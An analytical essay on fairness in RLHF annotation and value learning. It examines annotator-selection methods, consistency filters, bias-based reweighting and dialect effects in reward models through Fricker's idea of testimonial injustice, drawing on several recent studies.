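Teachers in these two studies receive random questions. The learner in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) chooses the question as well as the person. It keeps a region of plausible values for everything it is estimating, and at each step it picks the question and person that should shrink the region's volume most, which statisticians call a D-optimal design. For any given question, the best person is the one with the highest β²p(1 − p).

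Liu and colleagues prove that the best person to ask isn't always the one with the highest β. They conclude that a developer with legal questions should also consult non-lawyers, who may have valuable insights. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. In the model, a non-lawyer is useful because she makes mistakes at an informative rate. The model doesn't include the possibility that she sees something the lawyers miss.

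They also give each person a separate β for each type of question, which is a clear improvement for questions of knowledge. But suppose the 40 disputed comparisons in the ten-person example all concern one topic. Group B then has a β of −2.20 on that topic and 2.20 on everything else. Because the information formula squares β, a learner that allows negative values would ask group B about the disputed topic as often as it asks group A, and would treat each answer as evidence for the opposite one. A learner that doesn't allow negative values would set group B's β for that topic to zero and never ask the group about the one topic where it disagrees.

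### Pre-emptive testimonial injustice

Prejudice can lower someone's credibility so much that nobody asks for her word. Fricker calls this pre-emptive testimonial injustice. It happens before the speaker has said anything a hearer could disbelieve.

Passing someone over isn't always a wrong. A developer can't ask everyone everything, and a lawyer has no grounds for complaint if the learner asks a nurse about drug doses instead. Group B also loses little on the 60 comparisons where both groups want the same thing, since the learner can find out what that is from group A.

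The other 40 are different. *Varieties of testimonial injustice* explains that Fricker builds on a story by the philosopher Edward Craig about a small community whose members need true beliefs and look for informants better placed than themselves. The members of group B are the best-placed informants about what group B wants. The learner passes them over because it mistakes their different values for poor reporting.

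On Fricker's definition, this is an injustice only if prejudice causes the low β, and a formula can produce a low β without prejudice. But selection makes the mistake harder to correct than weighting does. Liu and colleagues estimate β from earlier data and then hold it fixed while the learner selects people. A learner that kept revising β would need new answers from group B, but at a gap of 1 it selects no one from that group. The newcomer who shares group A's values could overcome her group's figure with about nine answers, but only if the learner collects them.

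Like screening, selection leaves no record in the dataset of what group B would have said, and the group's members may not know that the learner passed them over.

A learner at a gap of 3 does ask group B, but asking them does not make their values count. Fricker also takes from Craig the distinction between an informant and a source of information. A guest who says it is raining is an informant. If she says nothing and her host notices her dripping umbrella, she is only a source of information. Fricker thinks testimonial injustice is wrong partly because it demotes someone from informant to source of information.

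Group B's members are in much the same position as the guest with the umbrella. The learner already believes that everyone prefers group A's answer. It asks group B because it expects them to give a different answer by mistake 28% of the time, and it uses those answers to measure how strong the supposedly shared preference is.

On a disputed comparison, a member of group B rejects group A's answer because she prefers the other one. The learner infers that everyone's preference for group A's answer is slightly weaker than it had estimated, which narrows the gap. If enough such answers bring the gap below about 2.4, group A becomes more informative again, so the learner returns to asking group A, whose members confirm the original order. Group B can therefore make the learner less sure how much better group A's answer is, but is unlikely to lead it to infer that anyone prefers the other one.

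### What selection saves and what safeguards cost

The case for selecting whom to ask is strong when people differ in how much they know or how carefully they answer. Annotators' time costs money, experts are scarce, and a learner that wastes its budget on people who click at random serves everyone badly, including minorities.

The benefit of also selecting people is less clear. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the average error was 1.25 when the learner chose both questions and people, 1.48 when it chose only questions, 2.16 when it chose only people, and 3.30 when it chose neither. Most of the reduction in error could be achieved by choosing questions alone, which excludes nobody.

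They also used the PRISM data, with annotators in 14 groups, questions in 22 topics and a limit of 5,000 comparisons. They then used the learned scores to pick the best of several answers. People's ratings of the chosen answers averaged 69.7 when the learner chose both the questions and the people, and 68.4 when it chose the questions but took people at random. On outside benchmarks, accuracy was between 0.7 and 11.5 percentage points lower when the learner did not choose the people. These are overall averages, so they do not show whether the groups the learner asked less often were served worse.

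Liu and colleagues report that selection still worked when they added errors to the β values. But the errors were random and always upwards, so the test does not cover a learner that consistently underrates one group.

Freedman and colleagues warn that β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a learner with biased estimates may ask some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and placing fairness constraints on who gets the questions. Such constraints include giving each group a minimum share of the questions and picking the person at random some of the time.

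The information formula gives the price of each rule in the ten-person example. The last column shows how many more questions the learner needs, at a gap of 1, to know the scores as precisely as it would by asking only group A:

| Rule | Answers from group B per 1,000 | Extra questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask the most informative person | 0 | None |
| Pick someone at random for one question in ten | 30 | 3% |
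| Give group B at least 10% of questions | 100 | 10% |
| Give group B its 30% share | 300 | 39% |

Choosing people at random takes little work and protects groups that the developer didn't think to list. Reserving a minimum share of the sample for a small group yields more answers from that group, but the developer has to know who belongs to it.

Neither rule is enough by itself. If group B gives 10% of the answers and its β stays at 0.32, its answers carry less than 2% of the total weight. The main benefit of paying for them is evidence that the β is wrong. If members of group B shared group A's values and reported them with 58% accuracy, two members answering the same question would agree about 51% of the time. They actually agree 82% of the time, because both are faithfully reporting the same preferences. Putting about 22 questions to two members each would, on average, produce evidence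 favouring faithful reporting over the 58% explanation by 100 to 1. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which comparisons the groups dispute. Random carelessness could not produce this much agreement, though a bias common to all of group B could.

After finding this, the developer can give group B its own scores on the disputed comparisons. The learner then has 140 gaps to estimate instead of 100, so it needs about 40% more answers for the same precision. The 30% share in the table requires roughly as many extra answers, but separate scores let the learner find out what group B wants. A learner that selects people by information would ask group B about those comparisons without a quota, because an answer from group B about its own preferences carries as much information as one from group A about its own.

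## Removing people whose answers are inconsistent

Comparing two members of group B with each other can show that they report faithfully. A developer can get similar evidence from a single person by asking her the same question twice. If her answers differ, at least one of them doesn't express a settled preference.

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should run such tests before training on people's answers, because many answers in RLHF datasets aren't genuine preferences. They also find that dropping the less consistent annotators changes which requests are labeled harmful in a dataset. Such a filter can remove people for what they think, depending on how the developer measures consistency, even though it doesn't compare anyone with the majority.

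### Asking the same question twice

In the ten-person example, each person marks the answer she prefers 90% of the time. She repeats herself if she marks it both times or slips both times:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

This is true of both groups, and equally true of the 40 disputed comparisons and the 60 shared ones. Scoring by agreement gave group A 90% and group B 58%. Scoring by self-consistency, which survey researchers call test–retest reliability, gives everyone 82%.

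The developer can work back from this figure to a person's accuracy. If c is the share of answers she repeats, her accuracy is

½(1 + √(2c − 1))

which comes to 90% when c is 0.82. The formula assumes that she slips independently each time and marks her real preference more often than not. A learner that used it would give all ten people the same weight.

Suppose the developer repeats 20 comparisons and keeps anyone who gives the same answer to at least 14 of them:

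| Annotator | Answers repeated | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Member of group A | 82% | 95% |
| Member of group B | 82% | 95% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 6% |
| Equally careful, with preferences half as strong | 62.5% | 33% |
| Equally careful, with a different idea of "helpful" | 82% | 95% |
| Always clicks the left-hand answer | 100% | 100% |

The test is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

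But the last three rows show the test's mistakes. The person with weaker preferences has the same β as everyone else, but the difference between the two answers matters only half as much to her. She therefore picks her favourite 75% of the time, and the test usually removes her. If a developer chooses comparisons that matter a lot to one group and little to another, the second group will look unreliable.

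The test also passes people who answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Each can apply her own reading consistently, so the developer believes her answers but misunderstands them. To detect this, developers need other methods, such as interviewing annotators or checking whether people from different groups who hold similar views still answer particular questions differently.

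Someone who always clicks on the left is easier to catch, because the developer can swap the two answers when repeating the question.

### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues sort unreliable answers by what went wrong. One category is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People without an opinion may still answer because they want to cooperate or don't want to seem ignorant.

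A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, such as when an annotator misunderstands the rating scale or doesn't read the answer.

These call for different treatment. Ignoring a non-attitude doesn't create a credibility deficit, since the person had no preference to report. A constructed preference carries some information, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interpreting it cautiously and asking better questions. They accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can defensibly train on it. For artifacts, they recommend fixing the task or screening annotators.

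Under the choice formula, an annotator with no preference between two answers looks the same as a careless one. Both choose at random, the first because her scores for the answers are equal and the second because her β is near zero. But the annotator with no preference may have firm views on the next comparison. Removing all her answers would lose those views, even though removing only this one would lose nothing.

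### Repeated ratings in PRISM

To measure how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of closely matching items that the same person had scored. They called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this measure, 136 of the 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent.

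The paper also reports that the typical annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure appears to come from a much larger pool in the appendix, where the researchers matched items by prompt. PRISM's users scored several answers to the same prompt, so many of these conflicts may just be people liking one answer more than another. The smaller pool partly shares this problem, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer.

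The strictest test required the same prompt, answer and model. It left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified each one by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The model answers "Hello" with a friendly greeting | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The model avoids saying whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
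| Measurement artifact | 4 | The model repeats the user's question word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

These cases show that some scores are close to meaningless, but they provide little evidence about values. Eighteen of the 44 were greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, and only four involved contested values. The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so they can't tell how often people repeat their answer when they see an identical item.

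Even the greeting's different scores could be explained if the annotator gave it 10 when the other models wrote something warmer and 100 when they wrote nonsense. A reward model trained on comparisons within one exchange would use only the order of the scores, so these shifts would not harm it.

### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues recruited 100 people online to each rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They gave an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle and one about trafficking children, and told people to use their own values and judgement in between, so the ratings are partly self-reports.

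Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency with seven pairs of similar requests. People's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one request was worse than the other, so different ratings could be sensible.

For the three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Those two scores are hard to defend together. However, annotators as a group also rated the first request about 15 points higher, so they may have seen a difference that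 the researchers didn't. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

In the other four pairs, 8% of the ratings were clearly opposite to what the researchers expected. One pair was a question about which household objects people use for self-injury, with and without an explanation that the writer wanted to avoid the risks. The researchers expected people to rate the version with the explanation as less harmful, but one annotator rated it 45 and the plain version 0. The researchers counted this as a non-attitude. That may be right, but someone who thinks people use reassuring explanations as cover could rate the version with the explanation higher every time.

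### What the filter does to harm ratings

The 7 pairs are too few to score individual annotators, so Ghafouri and colleagues built another measure from all of a person's ratings. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of her ratings

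A ratio of 1 means her ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across random requests. A lower ratio means they vary less within a theme, which the researchers treat as a sign of stable preferences.

They then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, and annotators' inconsistency ratios correlated with their mean harm ratings at −0.65. Dropping the less consistent half raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The abstract says that filtering shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves.

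The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. According to the appendix, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, or 11% of the 150 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine the effects of two opposite filters. It could also be correct for the consistent half alone if the simulation covered only about 91 requests. Even 11% would be a substantial change for a safety dataset.

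The ratio can't establish Ghafouri and colleagues' conclusion that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness, because it doesn't measure whether people give the same rating when asked again. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that ranged from benign to harmful, so a person who judges each one on its details should give varied ratings within a theme. Suppose one annotator gives 85 to anything that mentions self-harm, while another gives 20 to a worried parent's question and 90 to a request for methods. The second annotator may be the more careful of the two, but her ratings have a higher variance and a lower mean, so a filter that favours low ratios would tend to remove her.

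### Whether a bounded scale makes strict people look consistent

The ratio compares each annotator's variance within themes with her own overall variance, which mostly prevents her from looking consistent just because she rates everything near 100. If she gives every request between 90 and 100 regardless of theme, both variances are small, and her ratio is close to 1.

The scale can still distort the ratio when only some of a person's ratings pile up at one end. In this invented example, two people see the same differences between ten requests, but the strict one rates each request 60 points higher wherever the scale has room:

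| Annotator | Ratings of five serious requests | Ratio | Ratings of five milder requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.04 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.48 |
| Lenient | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.37 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 | 0.12 |

The strict person looks far more consistent on the serious theme because the scale hides the differences she sees, and the lenient person looks more consistent on the milder theme for the same reason. Averaged over both themes, their ratios are nearly equal.

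The limits of the scale could therefore help explain the correlation of −0.65 only if ratings cluster at the top more than at the bottom. That is possible, since requests that clearly belong to a harm theme are likely to be serious, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report checking it. Asking people to rate the same requests again would separate real instability from careful distinctions. This wouldn't entirely remove the effect of the scale, because someone who thinks a request is far worse than the top example can only give it 100 both times.

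### Who the filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether personal traits predict the inconsistency ratio, and found no useful predictors. Their PluriHarms model covered 97 annotators and included race, sex, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, use of social media, experience of toxic content online and three psychological factors. The effects were all small, and none was significant at the 5% level. They found much the same in PRISM.

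The filter appears to have removed a viewpoint, the more permissive judgements of harm, but there is no evidence that it removed a social group. The agreement scores in the ten-person example differ in an important way, because they always counted against the smaller group. The filter's score didn't use anyone's identity, and the researchers found no group that clearly lost out, so the filter doesn't meet Fricker's central definition. Her example of journal referees who distrusted a research method rather than a social group is closer, but those referees were prejudiced, and nothing suggests prejudice here.

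But a sample of 97 people is too small to rule out every group difference that would matter. The ratio varies little between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 after the model accounts for their traits. The estimate for women is 0.044 higher than for men, about half of that standard deviation, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.09. If the estimate is correct, a filter at the median would remove about 59% of women and 41% of men, other things being equal. For black annotators, the estimate is 0.031, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.11. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that small effects remain possible but say that the data show no moderate or large ones. However, these intervals include effects that are fairly large relative to the variation between annotators.

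People's backgrounds are somewhat related to how permissive they are. Li and colleagues found that annotators who were more educated, male or liberal tended to rate requests as less harmful, while those with more experience of online toxicity rated them as more harmful. Traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% with interactions between them, and race wasn't among the predictors the model selected. A filter against permissive ratings might therefore remove slightly more men, but the estimate for women in the other study suggests the opposite. Neither result is strong enough to establish which groups a developer would lose.

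In the PluriHarms model, the ratio varies much more between themes than between annotators. Themes account for about half of the variance that personal traits don't explain, and annotators for about 11%. A developer worried about unstable ratings would probably gain more by rewriting the questions on some themes than by removing people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by their measures would produce a better reward model.

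### Who fails attention checks

Some people contradict themselves because they aren't reading the questions. Survey researchers try to catch them with screeners, which look like ordinary questions but contain an instruction, such as to choose a particular option regardless of their opinion. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, showed that screeners can reveal inattentive people and reduce noise. They recommend using several screeners, since using only one is less effective at improving the data.

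They also found that passing correlates with politically relevant characteristics, so a study that excludes everyone who fails may no longer represent the population it sampled. Age and race are also modestly associated with passing some newer checks of whether people have read a passage.

Screeners don't test values, so failing several of them is much better evidence of carelessness than disagreeing with a majority. A developer who drops a careless member of group B has judged that person fairly. But the group's share of the pool then falls from three in ten to two in nine, even though its other members did nothing wrong. The developer can correct this by counting each of the remaining two as one and a half people, which restores the group's share to three in ten without using the careless answers.

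Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, so inattention can't be the whole explanation, but they give no figures for this.

### Distrusting an answer without distrusting the person

A learner can also judge each answer separately. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, replace a person's fixed β with a β for each answer. They use the Linda problem to explain why. People read that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

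In their method, a language model reads the question and the options and estimates the probability, D, that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the choice formula, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. An answer with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a β of about 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets about 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch.

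The person's other answers keep their full weight. A correct answer to the Linda problem also keeps its full weight, even though the question invites a mistake. On a small test, the trained model chose the correct answer 55% of the time when the researchers set β based on the answer, compared with 9% when they set it based on the question alone.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that psychologists and other researchers had designed to provoke biases. They simulated human annotators by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. On the larger dataset, a model trained with a fixed β of 1 chose the correct answer only about 2% of the time. With the variable β it did so 68% of the time, compared with 42% before this training. The gains depended on how well the judge detected each type of bias. The score rose by over 80 percentage points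 for the 21 types that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types on which it did little better than chance.

The Linda problem has a correct answer, and most people would presumably want to change theirs once they understood it. Discounting the mistake then serves the person who made it, as with the annotator who picked the answer with the wrong dose because it sounded more confident. It is harder to tell whether a preference is a mistake. Horter and colleagues mention people's tendency to favour immediate rewards as one source of biased answers, but an annotator who prefers advice that brings in a small sum today to advice that brings in more next year may have rent to pay. The researchers concede that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism, but they argue that they intervene only where long-running psychological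 experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

That limit matters because a judge with the wrong standard could silence group B without giving any of its members a low overall score. Suppose the judge shares group A's values and treats the opposite preference as a bias on the 40 disputed comparisons. With the β values above, a member of group B keeps almost all of her influence on the 60 comparisons where the groups agree. On the disputed ones, the learner gives a weight of 0.05 to the 90% of her answers that are sincere and 0.95 to the 10% that are slips. About two thirds of her remaining influence on those comparisons then supports the answer she doesn't want.

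## Reading stated values across dialects and ways of speaking

So far, annotators have mostly clicked on one of two answers. People can also tell a value learner in words what they want, how much they want it and why. But they phrase the same wish differently depending on where they grew up and whom they usually talk to. A learner can treat someone as sincere and still get her values wrong because it misreads her sentence. It can also interpret her correctly but give her less weight because of how she speaks, which can create a credibility deficit. These are different failures, although their results may look the same from outside.

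### What a speaker model does

To get from a sentence to a value, a learner needs a speaker model, which is an assumption about what a sincere, cooperative person would say if she held a given value. Several research groups have built such learners on the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory of language use from cognitive science. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Start with a literal listener, who takes words at face value.
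2. Imagine a speaker who chooses her words so that this listener will understand her.
3. Work backwards from the sentence to the values that would have led such a speaker to choose it.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) used this method to infer what a speaker values from her instructions and descriptions. According to the paper, most models of this kind assume the speaker and listener already agree on what words mean. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) also inferred values by modelling why a speaker chose her words.

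Suppose the longer answer in one of the 40 disputed comparisons suits group A and the shorter one suits group B. All ten people add a comment in the same style, such as "It might be nice if the answers were a little shorter". Members of group A speak plainly, so those with a strong wish would usually put it more forcefully. Members of group B think direct demands are rude and tend not to mention mild wishes at all. The learner starts out thinking that weak and strong preferences are equally likely:

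| Conventions the learner assumes | Chance of this wording if the preference is weak | Chance if it is strong | Probability that the preference is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| Group B's | 10% | 60% | 86% |

If a strong preference counts four times as much as a weak one, group A's seven comments add up to about 9.3. Group B's three comments add up to 10.7 when interpreted by group B's conventions, but only 4.0 by group A's. A system that adds up strengths would choose shorter answers if it interpreted group B correctly, and longer ones if it assumed everyone talks like group A. This mistake can happen even when the learner treats everyone as sincere and gives both groups the same β.

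Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, found real differences of this kind, though much smaller ones. They asked 49 British and American people to interpret sentences such as "You've been very helpful". The British participants took "very" to be stronger than the Americans did. They also took "quite" to be weaker, but only with negative words such as "boring" and "difficult". If a British writer calls long answers "quite boring", a learner that uses American conventions would therefore probably overestimate how much she minds them.

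Machino and colleagues then modelled a speaker who tries to be informative, kind and brief at once. She prefers sentences with a high value of

φᵢUᵢ + φₛUₛ − C

where Uᵢ measures how well the sentence conveys her meaning, Uₛ measures how kind it is, and C is the cost of the extra words. The weights φᵢ and φₛ set how much she cares about being informative and being kind. By one standard measure, the model fitted best when the meanings of the words, the weights and the cost could all differ between the two countries. A measure that penalises complexity more heavily favoured a model in which only the meaning of "quite" differed.

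The kindness term contributed almost nothing, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They suspect that their politeness ratings may have measured kindness poorly. Still, a developer who assumed that British people are just more polite, and corrected only for that, could have corrected for the wrong thing.

Language models also misread conventions. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tested them on taarof, a Persian system of courtesy in which people may at first refuse a gift they intend to accept. The models had most trouble with requests and compliments, where they often answered politely but missed the indirectness that Persian speakers expect. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) found that models often failed to recognise indirect Korean requests as requests, even when they had partly understood the words and the scene. Such errors were relatively rare in English.

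### When a simpler reading is safer

A more sophisticated speaker model doesn't always help. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two assumptions a robot could make when learning from a person's behaviour. It could assume that the person is literal and does what she wants, or that she is pedagogic and chooses whatever will best show the robot what she wants.

In their example, the robot has to work out whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with no idea whether grass is allowed, then sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden, but if it assumes she is pedagogic, it becomes certain. It may then be wrong if she was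 only going about her business.

Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot share a goal, a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. A teacher adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal person, in turn, does at least as well with that robot as with one that assumes she is teaching, because the literal robot already responds to her in the best possible way.

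They also tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. When people weren't teaching, the literal robot inferred the penalties more accurately than the robot that used the teaching model. It also did slightly better when people were teaching, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that people varied, because the teaching model described only 70% of the intended teachers better than the literal model did. But simulations showed that this variation couldn't explain the whole result.

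Milli and Dragan also show that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring what they want. It can gain predictive accuracy on behaviour that is easy to interpret anyway, while getting the ambiguous cases wrong. A model might therefore imitate a dialect convincingly and still misjudge what a particular hedge implies about how much the speaker wants something.

It doesn't follow that learners should take everyone literally. The experiment used routes through a grid rather than sentences, and the proof assumes that a teacher adapts to a literal robot. When a member of group B writes "It might be nice", she is following her community's conventions, which a literal learner doesn't share, so the proof doesn't apply to her.

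A learner can instead treat the speaker's conventions as unknown. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) studied a listener that had to infer a speaker's horizon, meaning how far ahead she was thinking. When the listener assumed too long a horizon, it overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener. When it inferred her horizon and values together, it drew more cautious conclusions and avoided this risk. In the ten-person example, a learner that assigns equal probability to both sets of conventions would put the chance of a strong preference at 57%, which is uncertain enough to justify a follow-up question.

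People adjust to how individual speakers use words. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes research in which listeners learned how likely an event had to be before a particular speaker would stop saying it "might" happen. Language models can adjust too, but unevenly. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), all the models responded to whether a speaker was literal or left things for the listener to infer, but one, Claude, hardly changed its ratings.

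### How reward models score African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models treat African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that Black people speak in the United States and Canada, with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. They compared it with what they call White Mainstream English (WME), better known as Standard American English.

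They began with RewardBench, a public set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. After removing programming questions, they had 1,843 examples, almost entirely in WME. They translated the prompts and both answers into AAL with two sets of automatic rules. Ten rules changed the grammar, for instance by dropping "is" from a question, and speakers of AAL had judged each one at least 91% accurate. Another ten changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated texts translated with these rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

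Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly from Twitter, that people had written or translated. The pairs had no prompts or rejected answers, so the researchers could use them only to check whether the models scored one dialect higher than the other.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models that did well on RewardBench, including some trained with direct preference optimisation. All 17 picked the preferred answer less often in African American Language (AAL) than in White Mainstream English (WME). The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the model correctly favoured a refusal in WME but favoured an answer that supplied a PIN in AAL. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen too little AAL in training.

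The models also scored the machine-translated AAL answers lower than the same answers in WME, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.5 is conventionally considered medium and 0.8 large). But on the human-written texts, six models significantly favoured WME, nine significantly favoured AAL, and two showed no significant preference. The difference could be because tweets without prompts are unlike the texts that reward models usually score. But the models may also have scored the translated texts lower partly because they sounded unnatural. The evidence for a general tendency to score AAL lower is therefore weaker than the evidence for the drop in accuracy, though unnatural translations could have contributed to that drop as well.

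Finally, Mire and colleagues checked whether the models favoured answers in the same dialect as the prompt. All 17 scored WME answers higher, whichever dialect the prompt used. Training a language model on these scores would push it towards answering AAL speakers in WME. Some AAL speakers may not mind. In a study the paper cites, AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used Standard American English. But the training would also push the model towards WME for speakers who would prefer answers in AAL.

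The study also assumes that the preferred answer stays the same after translation. Some of RewardBench's labels came from human judgements, and others from pairing a strong model's answer with a weaker one's. So the 4-point drop shows that the reward models apply existing preferences less accurately to AAL, but it doesn't show whether AAL speakers share those preferences.

### Whether models believe people less

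Mire and colleagues tested how reward models score texts, but not how much weight the models give to a speaker's account of her values. To test this directly, researchers could write a sincere statement such as "I prefer blunt answers" in two dialects and compare how much each version changes the learner's estimate of the speaker's values. Two studies from 2026 cover parts of this question.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models 35 short texts in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, another name for AAL. Each pair had the same content. The models answered yes or no to questions about the text or its writer:

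| Judgement | Change in the share of "yes" answers for the AAL version | Models showing the change |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

A model may judge someone uneducated and still accept what she says about her own preferences, but such judgments can reduce trust. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) cites an experiment in which people judged an email's sender less trustworthy when the email had spelling and grammar mistakes, although the content was the same.

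*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a language model believed another participant's reports. The model had to work out whether chips were coming from an urn with mostly red chips or one with mostly blue chips. The participant drew a chip and reported its colour. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model didn't know this and had to estimate the participant's reliability. An estimate of 50% makes the report uninformative, just as a β of zero does. The researchers changed only the description of the participant, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor".

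The gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort. It set the reliability at exactly 50% in 46% of sessions with Black-described participants, compared with 9% for white-described ones. When it made a judgement, it rated Black-described participants as slightly more reliable, at 85% against 81%. Its average rating over all sessions was 69% for Black-described participants and 78% for white-described ones.

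Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Terra dismissed participants described as white somewhat more often than those described as Black. Claude Opus 5 never dismissed anyone and trusted participants described as Black a little more, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 showed no significant difference in how often they dismissed each group. Developers therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

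The participants in this study reported facts about chips rather than their own values, and the prompts stated their race, much like the profiles used to predict reliability from background. A model that treats people fairly when told their race may still penalise them for their dialect. Törnberg found that all 19 models rated people with Black-sounding names as more hireable than people with white-sounding names, but rated writers of AAL as less hireable than writers of Standard American English.

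### Misunderstanding, disbelief and missing concepts

A learner can fail to understand a speaker's words, understand them but discount them, or lack the concept the speaker is using. Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice covers only the discounting, and only when identity prejudice causes it.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) rewrote 1,000 medical exam cases as accounts in different voices, keeping the original facts. In one, a patient with dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most models chose a type of dementia known for hallucinations, although they had chosen the correct type when the account said "no hallucinations" in clinical language. The models had no reason to think the patient was lying, but they misread the denial as a symptom. Across 12 models, accounts in the patients' own voices led to 26% more wrong answers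 than accounts in a clinical voice. But the patients' accounts were also longer and contained extra details, so the voice may not be the only cause.

Doctors' notes can lead a model to discount a patient's account. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that language models make different medical decisions when the wording casts doubt on patients, for example when someone "insists" on a symptom rather than "reports" it. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* describes earlier research that found more expressions of doubt about Black patients than about white patients in one clinic's notes. If a doctor writes "insists" out of racial prejudice and a model then gives the patient's account less weight, the case fits Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice well, because the credibility deficit comes from a person's prejudice.

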